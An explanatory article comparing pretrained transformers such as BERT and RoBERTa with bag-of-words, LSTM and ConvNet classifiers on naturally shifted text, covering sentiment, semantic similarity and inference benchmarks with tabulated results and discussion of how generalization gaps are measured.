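# Pretrained and from-scratch text models under natural distribution shift

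## What is being compared, and what counts as a natural shift?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, then usually test it on other examples from the same collection. In use, the text comes from other sources. A classifier trained on film reviews may have to label restaurant reviews, and one trained on last year's posts has to label this year's. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data for a task and its test data a distribution shift. Text from the same source as the training data is in-distribution (ID), and text from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD).

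Until about 2018 most classifiers either counted words or ran a small neural network over ready-made word vectors. In transformers such as BERT, which Google published that year, the whole network learns first from a large amount of unlabelled text and then from labelled examples. Transformers score higher on ordinary ID tests, but their scores could still drop as much as those of older models when the source changes. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* by running both families on the same shifted tests. They also checked whether a model's confidence falls on unfamiliar text.

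### From a review to a prediction

*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the review "predictable with no fun" in a worked example. The training set has three negative reviews and two positive ones, each a few words long.

A bag-of-words model ignores word order and keeps only how often each word occurs. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier of this type, computes a score for each label: the share of training reviews with that label, multiplied by the probability of each word of the new review among reviews with that label. "Predictable" and "no" each occur once in the negative training reviews and never in the positive ones, while "fun" occurs once in the positive ones only. "With" occurs nowhere in training, so the classifier drops it. The method also adds one to every count, since otherwise a single missing word would turn a whole product into zero.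 The negative reviews contain 14 words, the positive ones 9, and the vocabulary has 20 entries, which gives:

- negative: 3/5 × (2 × 2 × 1) / 34³ ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁵
- positive: 2/5 × (1 × 1 × 2) / 29³ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵

The model correctly predicts "negative", but partly by luck. It counts "no" as a complaint and "fun" as praise, without connecting the two. The dropped word suggests another weakness, which is that such a model has little to count in a phone review full of terms that never occur in film reviews.

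Static word vectors ease that problem. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe use a large body of text to give each word one fixed vector, a list of numbers, so that words which occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The simplest such classifier averages the vectors of all the words in the review and passes the average to a small neural network, which outputs the label. A word missing from the labelled reviews can still contribute, because its vector resembles those of words that are present. Averaging still discards word order, and words with similar surroundings can differ in meaning. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" among the word2vec vectors was "good", presumably because the two words fill the same slots in a sentence.

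A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes the same vectors in order, one word at a time. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how the network keeps a context vector as its memory and updates it at each word through "gates", which are sets of learned multipliers mostly close to 0 or 1. A forget gate erases parts of the context, an add gate writes in new information, and an output gate selects what goes into the current hidden state. After the last word, the hidden state goes to a classifier. In the example, the context can still contain information about "no" when the network processes "fun", so the network can learn that the combination signals a complaint.

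A convolutional network, or ConvNet, looks for short patterns instead. Kim's version slides a set of filters along the review. Each filter multiplies the vectors in a window of *h* words by its own weights **w**, adds a constant *b* and applies a non-linear function *f*:

c_i = f(**w** · **x**_{i:i+h−1} + b)

One filter might produce a high value for "with no fun" and low values elsewhere. The network keeps only each filter's highest value across the text, a step called max pooling, and bases the label on those values. Kim used windows of three, four and five words with 100 filters for each width, so the final layer receives 300 numbers regardless of the review's length. No single filter covers two words that are more than five positions apart.

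Each layer of a transformer recomputes the vector of every word from all the words around it, rather than only those in a window, so "fun" after "no" gets a different vector from "fun" in "the most fun film of the summer". BERT's training sets it apart just as much. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this training in two stages. During pretraining, the procedure picks 15% of the words or word pieces in a text at random. It replaces 80% of those with a blank, swaps 10% for random words and leaves 10% alone. The network is trained to assign a high probability to the original word in each chosen place. To fill the gap in "lunch was …" with "delicious", it has to draw on what people tend to write about lunches. The text doesn't need to be labelled, and BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books.

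In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers add a small classification layer to the pretrained network and train on labelled reviews, adjusting the new layer and usually the pretrained weights too. BERT, with about 100 million parameters, is small compared with current language models, and Jurafsky and Martin note that people now more often prompt pretrained models in plain language instead of fine-tuning them.

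### A loose label: "from scratch"

Researchers often contrast pretrained transformers with models trained "from scratch", but only the bag-of-words model literally fits that phrase. ConvNets usually take a matrix with one word vector per row as input, and *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives word2vec and GloVe as the typical sources of those vectors. LSTMs and word-averaging models generally start from the same pretrained vectors.

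Pretrained word vectors improve accuracy considerably. Kim trained several versions of one ConvNet on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The version with random initial word vectors reached 82.7% accuracy, the one with fixed word2vec vectors reached 86.8%, and one that combined a fixed copy of the vectors with an adjustable copy reached 88.1%. The word2vec vectors came from 100 billion words of Google News, about thirty times the text that BERT processed. The older neural models therefore already benefited from unlabelled text, but they lacked a pretrained encoder, the part of the network that combines separate words into a representation of the whole text. In a "from-scratch" model, the encoder learns only from the labelled examples of the task, and the contrast with BERT holds in that narrower sense.

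### Natural shifts and artificial ones

A natural distribution shift comes from a real change in source, genre, topic, author or period. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) divides these shifts into changes of genre, such as from professional critics to lay reviewers, and changes of sub-population within a genre, such as from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of Chinese ones.

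Adversarial edits do not count as natural shifts. An attacker starts from a text that the model classifies correctly and alters it until the answer flips, for instance by turning "place" into "plcae", substituting synonyms or appending a nonsense phrase. The result describes a worst case, because the attacker searches for whatever hurts a particular model most. Synthetic noise, such as random typos, involves no search, but the experimenter still manufactures the change. Hendrycks and colleagues left out adversarial examples, arguing that they often have little to do with how models perform in practice. Calderon, Porat and colleagues tested models on more than 14,000 natural shifts in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023), and concluded that challenge sets, which experimenters build to be difficult, tend to exaggerate how badly models cope with new sources.

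Some cases fall between natural and artificial shifts. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed over 400 papers and gave a separate category to natural texts that researchers split artificially, for example by putting all the long sentences in the test set. Few users would ever encounter that split. A split by cuisine or product type counts as natural here because a deployed classifier could well face such a change.

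Natural shifts also differ in what changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of texts p(*x*) changes, but p(*y*|*x*), the relation between a text *x* and its correct label *y*, stays the same. A model that has properly learned the task could then, in principle, perform as well as before. Under label shift, p(*y*|*x*) itself changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is negative about software but positive about mascara. No classifier can label both correctly from those words alone, however it was pretrained. Most studies of new domains assume covariate shift, but real changes of domain often involve some label shift too.

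By convention, whether a text is OOD for a pretrained model depends only on the labelled training data for the task. Restaurant reviews are OOD for a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, even if its pretraining text included similar restaurant reviews.

### The four tasks

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of task.

- Sentiment analysis asks whether a text is favourable. "Entirely predictable and lacks energy" is negative. Some datasets ask for a star rating instead.
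- Natural language inference asks how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a first, the premise: does it follow, contradict the premise, or neither? In an example that Jurafsky and Martin take from the MultiNLI dataset, the premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis is "Tourist Information offices are never of any help". The label is contradiction.
- Paraphrase detection asks whether two sentences mean the same, as "The court overturned the ruling" and "The judges threw out the decision" do. Semantic similarity is the graded version. The model gives each pair a number, and the score is the correlation of those numbers with human ratings.
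- Reading comprehension supplies a passage and a question. If the passage mentions that a bridge opened in November 2014 and the question is when it opened, the model should return "November 2014". A strict measure, exact match, gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference.

### Scores, gaps and two cautions

The ID score is a model's result on test examples from its training source, and the OOD score is its result on examples from another source. The generalization gap is the ID score minus the OOD score. A classifier trained on film reviews, with 92% accuracy on test film reviews and 87% on restaurant reviews, has a gap of 5 points.

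This gap is simple to compute, but it is easy to misread because the second test set may simply be harder. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about three sources, A, B and C. They call the gap the source drop, and they also compute a target drop, which is how far the model falls short of one trained on the new source.

| Trained on → tested on | ID score | OOD score | Score of a model trained on the new source | Gap | Target drop |
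|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A → C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C → A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |

The moves from A to B and from A to C produce the same 15-point gap. But on C the transferred model beats a model trained on C, so that gap is due entirely to the difficulty of C. In the move from C to A, the score rises, but the model still scores 5 points lower than a model trained on A would. In general, the gap equals the target drop plus the difference in difficulty between the two sources.

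Across the fine-tuned transformers that Calderon and colleagues tested, the difference in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the gap for natural language inference and 75% for question answering, but only 34% for sentiment. The target drop would be a better measure, but it requires labelled training data from every new source, which many benchmarks lack. Differences in difficulty affect comparisons between models less. If BERT and an LSTM are evaluated on the same two test sets, the change in difficulty is the same for both, so the difference between their gaps is more informative than the size of either gap.

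Even then, a small gap can make a weak model look more robust than it is, because its score has less room to fall. On a balanced task with two labels, random guessing gets 50%, so a model with an ID score of 60% can fall only 10 points before it does no better than guessing, while one with 95% can fall 45. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that a bag-of-words model might also look stable because it is too simple to fit its training data closely, and so is less sensitive to that data's peculiarities. Suppose such a model drops from 70% to 67% and a transformer drops from 95% to 88%. The transformer's gap is more than twice as large, but it is still far more useful on the new source, so a gap should be reported together with the OOD score.

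### Why expect losses at all?

Much of the reason is shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training source but not in general. The tourist office example contains one. People who write contradictions for a dataset often just negate the premise, so "no" and "never" become signs of contradiction, and Hupkes and colleagues cite experiments in which models found the right label from the hypothesis alone. A paraphrase model can rely on shared words, which fails for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". A reading comprehension model can answer any "when" question with the nearest date. A sentiment model can learn that "predictable" is a complaint, which is reliable in film reviews but wrong in a review of a car's brakes. An ID test set contains the same cues as the training data, so shortcuts raise the ID score, and Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution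 Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, warn that high accuracy may be inflated for this reason. On a new source, the cue disappears or predicts the opposite label. Pretraining does not obviously prevent this. Earlier work had found that pretrained transformers relied heavily on such cues, so Hendrycks and colleagues regarded the models' robustness as an open question before they ran their tests.

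## Do pretrained classifiers lose less on shifted sentiment data?

Pretrained classifiers lose clearly less on film reviews. The better older networks lose about as little as pretrained ones on restaurant reviews, and results on tweets and product reviews depend on the source.

### The benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues built their test from seven existing datasets. When a dataset had metadata, such as a restaurant's cuisine or a text's origin, they used the metadata to split the examples by source. They also paired two separate collections of film reviews.

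| Dataset | Task | Sources | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Sentiment, two labels | Short excerpts by professional critics; full-length reviews by ordinary viewers | Accuracy |
| Yelp | Sentiment, two labels | Reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants | Accuracy |
| Amazon | Sentiment, one to five stars | Five categories of clothing and shoes; music; films | Accuracy |
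| STS-B | Semantic similarity | Two sources of news text, two of captions | Correlation |
| ReCoRD | Reading comprehension | CNN; Daily Mail | Exact match |
| MultiNLI | Natural language inference | Telephone calls, letters, face-to-face conversations | Accuracy |

They compared thirteen models. Eight were older: a bag-of-words model, six models that combined word2vec or GloVe vectors with an average, an LSTM or a ConvNet, and DocQA, a reading comprehension system that uses GloVe vectors. The other five were transformers: BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa (similar to BERT Large but pretrained on more text), and the more compact ALBERT and DistilBERT. They did not run every model on every test.

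The researchers tuned each model's settings on validation data from its own training source, then tested the model on the new source without changing it. They used no text from the new source, labelled or unlabelled, to train the models on the task. Domain adaptation methods do use such text, but they apply to a different situation, in which a developer can collect examples from the new source and so already knows that the shift is coming.

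### Film reviews

The film reviews allow a comparison in both directions. In this table, the number in brackets is the change from the ID score. The last column is the mean of a model's two losses, calculated from the published results.

| Model | SST-2 → SST-2 | SST-2 → IMDb | IMDb → IMDb | IMDb → SST-2 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 (−6.8) | 85.9 | 78.3 (−7.6) | 7.2 |
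| Average, word2vec | 81.4 | 76.4 (−5.0) | 84.8 | 68.5 (−16.3) | 10.7 |
| Average, GloVe | 80.3 | 74.5 (−5.8) | 83.5 | 77.5 (−6.1) | 6.0 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 (−9.5) | 89.9 | 63.7 (−26.3) | 17.9 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 (−5.3) | 91.3 | 79.9 (−11.4) | 8.4 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 (−4.4) | 91.0 | 83.0 (−8.0) | 6.2 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 (−3.8) | 91.0 | 80.0 (−10.9) | 7.4 |
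| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 (−4.4) | 91.8 | 87.6 (−4.3) | 4.4 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 (−5.3) | 92.9 | 88.6 (−4.3) | 4.8 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 (−2.8) | 94.3 | 91.0 (−3.4) | 3.1 |

The cleanest comparison is between two models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy. When trained and tested on IMDb, the GloVe LSTM reached 91.3% and BERT Base 91.8%, so an ordinary test gives little reason to prefer BERT. When the same models were tested on SST-2, the LSTM scored 79.9% and BERT 87.6%, so BERT made 38% fewer errors.

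Better transfer explains only part of that 7.7-point difference. BERT is also better at short excerpts in general, leading by 4.5 points when both models train on SST-2 itself. The other 3.2 points come from the LSTM's larger loss when it trains on a different source. Calderon and colleagues call this loss the target drop, and it is 7.5 points for the LSTM and 4.3 for BERT.

A new test set can be harder for one model than for another. When trained and tested on the same source, the word2vec ConvNet scores 5.7 points lower on SST-2 than on IMDb, whereas BERT Base does equally well on both. That gap accounts for most of the 8 points the ConvNet loses when it is trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2. The IMDb-trained ConvNet scores only 2.3 points below one trained on SST-2, a smaller target drop than BERT's. When the models are trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the ConvNet scores 10 points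 below its IMDb-trained counterpart, and BERT only 4.3 points below its own.

Averaging a model's two losses removes this distortion, because each dataset serves once as the ID test and once as the OOD test. By this average, every transformer lost less (3.1 to 4.8 points) than every older model (6.0 to 17.9 points).

The ranking can differ for a single direction of shift. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the GloVe ConvNet lost 3.8 points and BERT Large lost 5.3, so the ConvNet had the smaller generalization gap. But BERT Large was still more accurate on IMDb, at 88.3% versus 81.0% for the ConvNet.

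The word2vec LSTM lost the most between IMDb and SST-2. Its score dropped 26.3 points, falling below even the bag-of-words model's, while the same type of network with GloVe vectors lost less than half as much. Hendrycks and colleagues report one score per model without the variation between training runs, so an unlucky run may account for part of the drop.

Other networks also lose a lot on this pair. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, trained LSTMs and ConvNets on the same two sources with ten random seeds each, starting from random word vectors instead of word2vec or GloVe. Averaged over both directions, the LSTM dropped from 90.7% to 71.9% and the ConvNet from 92.9% to 72.1%. These losses of 19 and 21 points are larger than any mean loss in the table, despite high ID scores. This suggests that pretrained word vectors had already given the older models some protection, but the comparison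 can't isolate the vectors' effect because the training sets and settings also differ.

### Restaurants and products

On Yelp, most of the pretrained models' advantage disappears. The data covers four cuisines, which gives twelve possible shifts from one cuisine to another. On average across these shifts, the two ConvNets, BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa each lost between 0.7 and 0.9 points. The word2vec LSTM lost 0.8 and the GloVe LSTM 1.3, while DistilBERT gained about half a point. Only the models that ignore word order did clearly worse, with average losses of 2.4 to 3.9 points.

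| Model | Mean ID accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.4 | 82.9 | 2.5 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 89.0 | 87.6 | 1.3 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 90.2 | 89.4 | 0.7 |
| BERT Base | 91.3 | 90.5 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 92.2 | 0.9 |

The transformers have the highest accuracy on both the old and new cuisines, and their lead is about the same on each. Small differences here mean little. All but one of the published Yelp scores are multiples of 0.2, which is what test sets of 500 reviews would produce. If the sets were that small, a score near 90% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than most of the losses.

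The exception is the move from Italian to Chinese restaurants, where the GloVe LSTM lost 6.4 points, the GloVe ConvNet 5.0 and the bag-of-words model 7.6, while all four transformers lost 2 points or less. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the transformers as typically the most robust on Yelp. They were more robust than the ConvNets on this move, but hardly more so on average.

The researchers took 50,000 Amazon reviews from each category and had BERT Base predict the number of stars. Its accuracy held up between closely related categories, such as men's, women's and baby clothing, but dropped sharply when it was trained on baby clothing reviews and tested on music reviews. The drop is not surprising, because those reviews share little beyond general words of praise and complaint. The published Amazon results can't show an advantage for pretraining because they include no older model for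 comparison.

Ng and colleagues' from-scratch LSTM and ConvNet lost about 3 points on average when trained on one of Amazon's ten largest categories and tested on another, and about 1.5 points on shifts within clothing. On Yelp cuisines, where the models predicted stars instead of two labels, they lost 1.2 and 0.7 points. These averages can hide a large loss on a single shift, such as baby clothing to music. Still, most shifts within Amazon or within Yelp seem mild for both pretrained and from-scratch models, so they are poor tests for a difference between the two.

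### Are the film reviews too alike?

The clearest result therefore comes from the film reviews, but Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that SST and IMDb are too similar for a rigorous OOD test. They used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning, and averaged the vectors of all the texts in each dataset. They then computed the cosine similarity between the averages of each pair of datasets, on a scale where identical averages score 100. SST and IMDb scored 84.62, the third-highest of 21 pairs of sentiment datasets, while SST and Yelp scored 19.43.

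The measure mainly captures what the texts are about, and averaging discards much of the rest. Both datasets are about films, but their texts differ in length. In the versions that Yuan and colleagues used, a text has about 19 words in SST and about 230 in IMDb. A long review usually repeats its verdict several times, so a classifier can miss most of the repetitions and still get the label right. A one-sentence excerpt may contain only one phrase that indicates the verdict.

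The similarity does not predict how much a model loses, either. The same researchers trained T5-large, another pretrained transformer, on Amazon reviews. It scored 89.25% on Yelp and 47.38% on DynaSent, a set of deliberately difficult sentences, even though DynaSent is more similar to Amazon (57.30) than Yelp is (49.22).

The older models' losses are the best evidence against the objection that moving from IMDb to SST-2 hardly counts as a shift. The word2vec LSTM is an outlier, with a loss of 26.3 points, but the other older models still lost between 6.1 and 16.3. BERT handles the same shift easily, and that difference is part of what the comparison is meant to detect.

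Yuan and colleagues chose their test sets partly by how far T5-large's performance fell, preferring sets on which it did badly. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it would bias a comparison between pretrained and from-scratch models. Test sets chosen because a transformer did badly on them will make transformers look fragile, and the selection doesn't show how an LSTM would have done.

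Their criticism does limit what we can conclude from the film results. A classifier trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2 can still use everything it has learned about acting, plots and endings. BERT's loss of about 4 points is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the subject and the website change as well.

### From films to products, tweets and restaurants

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tested such larger changes in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. As a baseline for another experiment, they trained five classifiers on 3,400 ordinary IMDb reviews and applied them to Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. The Amazon set covered six categories, including beauty products, appliances and software.

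Two of the classifiers, naive Bayes and a support vector machine (SVM), use weighted word counts. The BiLSTM processes the text in both directions and starts from random word vectors. The ELMo classifier is partly pretrained. A pretrained LSTM supplies a context-dependent vector for each word, and a new LSTM learns the task from those vectors. The fifth classifier is BERT Base. Brackets again show the change from the ID score.

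| Model | IMDb (ID) | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 | 66.9 (−15.5) | 64.6 (−17.8) | 77.5 (−4.9) |
| SVM | 85.1 | 74.7 (−10.4) | 61.2 (−23.9) | 81.8 (−3.3) |
| BiLSTM | 80.4 | 65.9 (−14.5) | 55.3 (−25.1) | 78.0 (−2.4) |
| ELMo with LSTM | 82.4 | 79.1 (−3.3) | 69.5 (−12.9) | 82.0 (−0.4) |
| BERT Base | 90.2 | 80.0 (−10.2) | 79.3 (−10.9) | 85.3 (−4.9) |

BERT has the highest accuracy in every column, but it does not always lose the least. On Amazon it lost about as much as the SVM, and on Yelp it lost more than the SVM and the BiLSTM. Its lead over the SVM was 5.1 points on the ID test (IMDb), 5.3 on Amazon and 3.5 on Yelp, so its lead on Amazon and Yelp was about what one would expect from the ID test. The lead grew substantially only on Twitter, where it reached 18.1 points.

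Part of that growth came from the three new test sets having unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, which can raise the score of a model that happens to favour the more common label. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, ran a similar comparison on balanced sets. On Twitter, BERT scored 72.6%, the SVM 63.1% and naive Bayes 63.7%. The BiLSTM, now with an attention layer, scored 50.7%, no better than guessing. BERT's lead over the SVM on Twitter shrank to 9.5 points, about half its original size. Its lead was 5.5 points on Amazon and 2.4 on Yelp.

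The main experiment of the 2019 paper offers a partial explanation. Kaushik and colleagues paid people to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, with no unnecessary changes, so a negative review of a horror film became a positive one. The SVM had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 54.3% on the rewritten reviews, while BERT's fell only from 90.2% to 86.1%.

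In another test, the researchers deleted the passages that people had changed from the training reviews, leaving mostly text unrelated to the sentiment. The SVM and the BiLSTM still learned to label normal reviews with 58% and 60% accuracy, while BERT learned nothing useful and scored 49%. The researchers suggest that BERT may have benefited from a larger body of text in which such accidental patterns did not hold.

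Rewritten reviews are an artificial shift, but the figures fit the Twitter result, since a classifier that relies on film genres would find few useful cues in a tweet. They fit the Amazon result less well, because BERT lost as much as the SVM there despite relying far less on genre words. Something other than this kind of shortcut must therefore have caused much of BERT's loss.

Pretraining also did not protect against wrong labels in the training data. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) flipped 30% of the training labels on film reviews. The transformers' average accuracy fell from 94.3% to 80.4%, while the LSTMs' fell only from 86.3% to 82.9%.

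### Later encoders

More recent work mostly leaves out the older models. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) includes results for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on IMDb, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes, the website from which SST's excerpts come. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 84.8% on IMDb to 69.5% on Rotten Tomatoes, a much larger drop than the 3.4 points it lost in the 2020 benchmark. The target drop accounts for only about 4 points of this, since a RoBERTa model trained on Rotten Tomatoes reached 73.7% there, and the rest reflects a harder test set. The ID scores are also low throughout. BERT reached 75.1% on IMDb, compared with 91.8% in the earlier study, so these models had probably learned the task poorly.

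*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) is the closest study to a rerun with current encoders. In it, Tran, Lahni and colleagues compared Qwen3-Embedding, a family of text encoders with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with RoBERTa Base, which has 125 million. They left the pretrained weights unchanged, trained a small network on top with about 72,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews, and tested the result on 872 excerpts from SST-2.

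| Encoder | Yelp (ID) | Amazon (ID) | SST-2 (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Base | 95.1 | 91.8 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 95.3 | 92.9 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 97.2 | 94.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 97.6 | 95.0 | 91.3 |

The smallest Qwen encoder gives the most informative comparison because its ID scores are almost the same as RoBERTa's, yet it scores 4.4 points higher on film reviews. BERT was similarly better than an LSTM with the same ID score. But even the largest Qwen encoder scored 3.7 points lower on SST-2 than on Amazon and 6.3 points lower than on Yelp.

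These scores come from models that also received unlabelled SST-2 text during training, which the 2020 benchmark did not allow. The extra text seems to have made little difference, since the three Qwen encoders had F1 scores of 87.8%, 92.8% and 91.8% in separate runs without adaptation. F1 is close to accuracy on balanced data. Tran and colleagues also tested on financial news, but with only 93 examples. The 8-billion-parameter encoder's F1 score there was 94% under one training procedure and 42% under another, which is too unstable to support a conclusion.

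Contamination is harder to rule out. SST-2 has been public since 2013, and Tran and colleagues warn that large encoders' pretraining data may include such test sets. Some of the newer models' advantage on film reviews could then come from memorized test examples.

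## Does the advantage hold for inference, similarity and paraphrase?

Pretrained models have a huge advantage in sentence similarity, although part of it comes from comparing them with weak baselines. In inference, they lose about half as much performance as older models when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. In paraphrase detection, their lead is about the same on new data as on familiar data, but it disappears on sentence pairs that researchers built to defeat word matching.

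### Sentence similarity

The widest gaps in the benchmark of Hendrycks and colleagues come from STS-B, in which people rated pairs of sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). The captions describe images or short videos (MSRvid), and the news text comes from headlines or a collection called MSRpar. The researchers trained each model on one source and tested it on the other in the same genre. Scores are correlations multiplied by 100, so zero means no linear relation to the human ratings. The last column is calculated from the published results.

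| Model | Images → videos | Videos → images | Headlines → MSRpar | MSRpar → headlines | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 39.7 → 4.4 | 60.7 → 19.3 | 26.8 → 10.1 | 47.0 → −9.7 | 37.6 |
| Average, GloVe | 61.2 → 6.1 | 66.8 → 11.1 | 53.4 → 25.9 | 50.9 → 7.0 | 45.6 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 75.7 → 38.3 | 85.9 → 45.6 | 66.2 → −1.9 | 46.7 → 10.3 | 45.6 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 79.8 → 43.1 | 85.6 → 49.0 | 69.9 → 25.4 | 46.7 → 15.6 | 37.2 |
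| ConvNet, GloVe | 81.8 → 57.8 | 87.4 → 51.9 | 69.6 → 10.9 | 46.2 → 30.6 | 33.5 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 78.8 → 73.0 | 8.0 |
| BERT Large | 92.8 → 90.5 | 93.9 → 86.8 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 81.6 → 71.7 | 11.0 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2 → 94.3 | 94.9 → 90.4 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 86.8 → 83.9 | 5.8 |

When trained on image captions, the word2vec LSTM drops from 75.7 on those captions to 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa stays at 94. The video captions are not harder, since the same LSTM reaches 85.9 when trained on them. The target drop, which is the shortfall against a model trained on the new source, is 47.6 points for the LSTM and 0.6 for RoBERTa.

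The transformers' scores also drop on news text. BERT Large loses 24.7 points when it is trained on headlines and tested on MSRpar. Some of that loss occurs because MSRpar is difficult, and BERT Large scores only 81.6 even when trained on it. But that is still 18 points higher than its score after training on headlines. The word2vec LSTM scores −1.9 on the same shift, so its ratings are useless there.

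The older models do very badly, and it seems likely that training on one small source made worse a set of word vectors that had worked tolerably well before. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged the GloVe vectors of each sentence, without any training on similarity data, and compared the averages. They got a correlation of 58.0 on the full STS-B test set and between 55 and 71 on five earlier similarity datasets. The GloVe averages that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on a single source scored between 6.1 and 25.9 on the new one. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Reimers and Gurevych used a different measure of correlation and mixed several sources in one test. STS-B has only 5,749 training pairs across all its sources, which is very few for a network that has to learn its encoder from them, and a better-designed older model would probably have lost less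 accuracy on the new source.

### Encoding two sentences apart or together

The comparison has another flaw. The older models in the benchmark encode each sentence separately, as vectors **u** and **v**, and their similarity rating is the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

A model that encodes each sentence separately has to fit everything that matters about a sentence into one vector before comparing the two. Standard BERT fine-tuning instead joins the two sentences into one sequence. Each layer then updates each word's vector using the words of both sentences, so the network can match "guitar" in one sentence directly with "instrument" in the other. The transformers therefore had two advantages, pretraining and joint encoding, and the STS-B results alone don't show how much each contributed.

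Sentence-BERT is a version of BERT that encodes sentences separately and compares them by cosine similarity, so comparing it with BERT gives an estimate of the effect of joint encoding. Reimers and Gurevych tested both models on STS-B and on 6,000 pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. For the arguments, they first mixed all three topics in training and testing, then trained on two topics and tested on the third.

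| Test | BERT Base, joint | BERT Base, separate | BERT Large, joint | BERT Large, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 84.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| Arguments, familiar topics | 74.8 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Arguments, new topic | 57.2 | 50.7 | 60.3 | 53.1 |

The two versions score about the same on familiar data, but on a new topic separate encoding loses about 7 points more than joint encoding. Reimers and Gurevych suggest that joint encoding lets BERT compare the arguments word by word, while separate encoding has to place sentences about an unfamiliar topic correctly in a vector space. If the effect is similar in size on STS-B, it explains a minor part of the gap between the worst transformer and the best older model, which averages more than 20 points. The joint version of BERT also lost 16 to 18 points on the new topic, so a change of topic can hurt pretrained models badly even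 within one website genre.

The same paper also compares InferSent, an LSTM that starts from GloVe vectors, with Sentence-BERT, a pretrained transformer. Both encode sentences separately and learned from the same two large inference datasets. Without any training on similarity, InferSent averaged 65.0 across seven similarity datasets and the base version of Sentence-BERT averaged 74.9. The pretrained transformer's advantage therefore remains when neither model can compare the sentences directly, but it shrinks to about 10 points.

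Joint encoding can also make predictions inconsistent. In *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) fine-tuned BERT on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled for whether they mean the same thing. Swapping the order of the questions changed BERT's prediction for 3.7% of pairs, and BERT labelled 2.4% of identical pairs as non-paraphrases. A model based on cosine similarity cannot make either error, because the cosine is the same in both orders and always 1 for identical vectors.

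### Inference across genres

For natural language inference, Hendrycks and colleagues trained transformers on the telephone conversations in MultiNLI and tested them on letters and face-to-face conversations. BERT Base scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa scored 89.6% on telephone conversations and stayed within half a point of that on the other two, and even DistilBERT lost no more than 1.9 points. The researchers took this as evidence that pretrained transformers can withstand various shifts, but they reported no results for older models on this test.

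Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They trained a simple model on single genres. It represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, so it ignores word order. After training on telephone conversations, it reached 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a point more than on telephone conversations. BERT is far more accurate, but this model, which has no pretrained encoder, also shows no loss on this shift.

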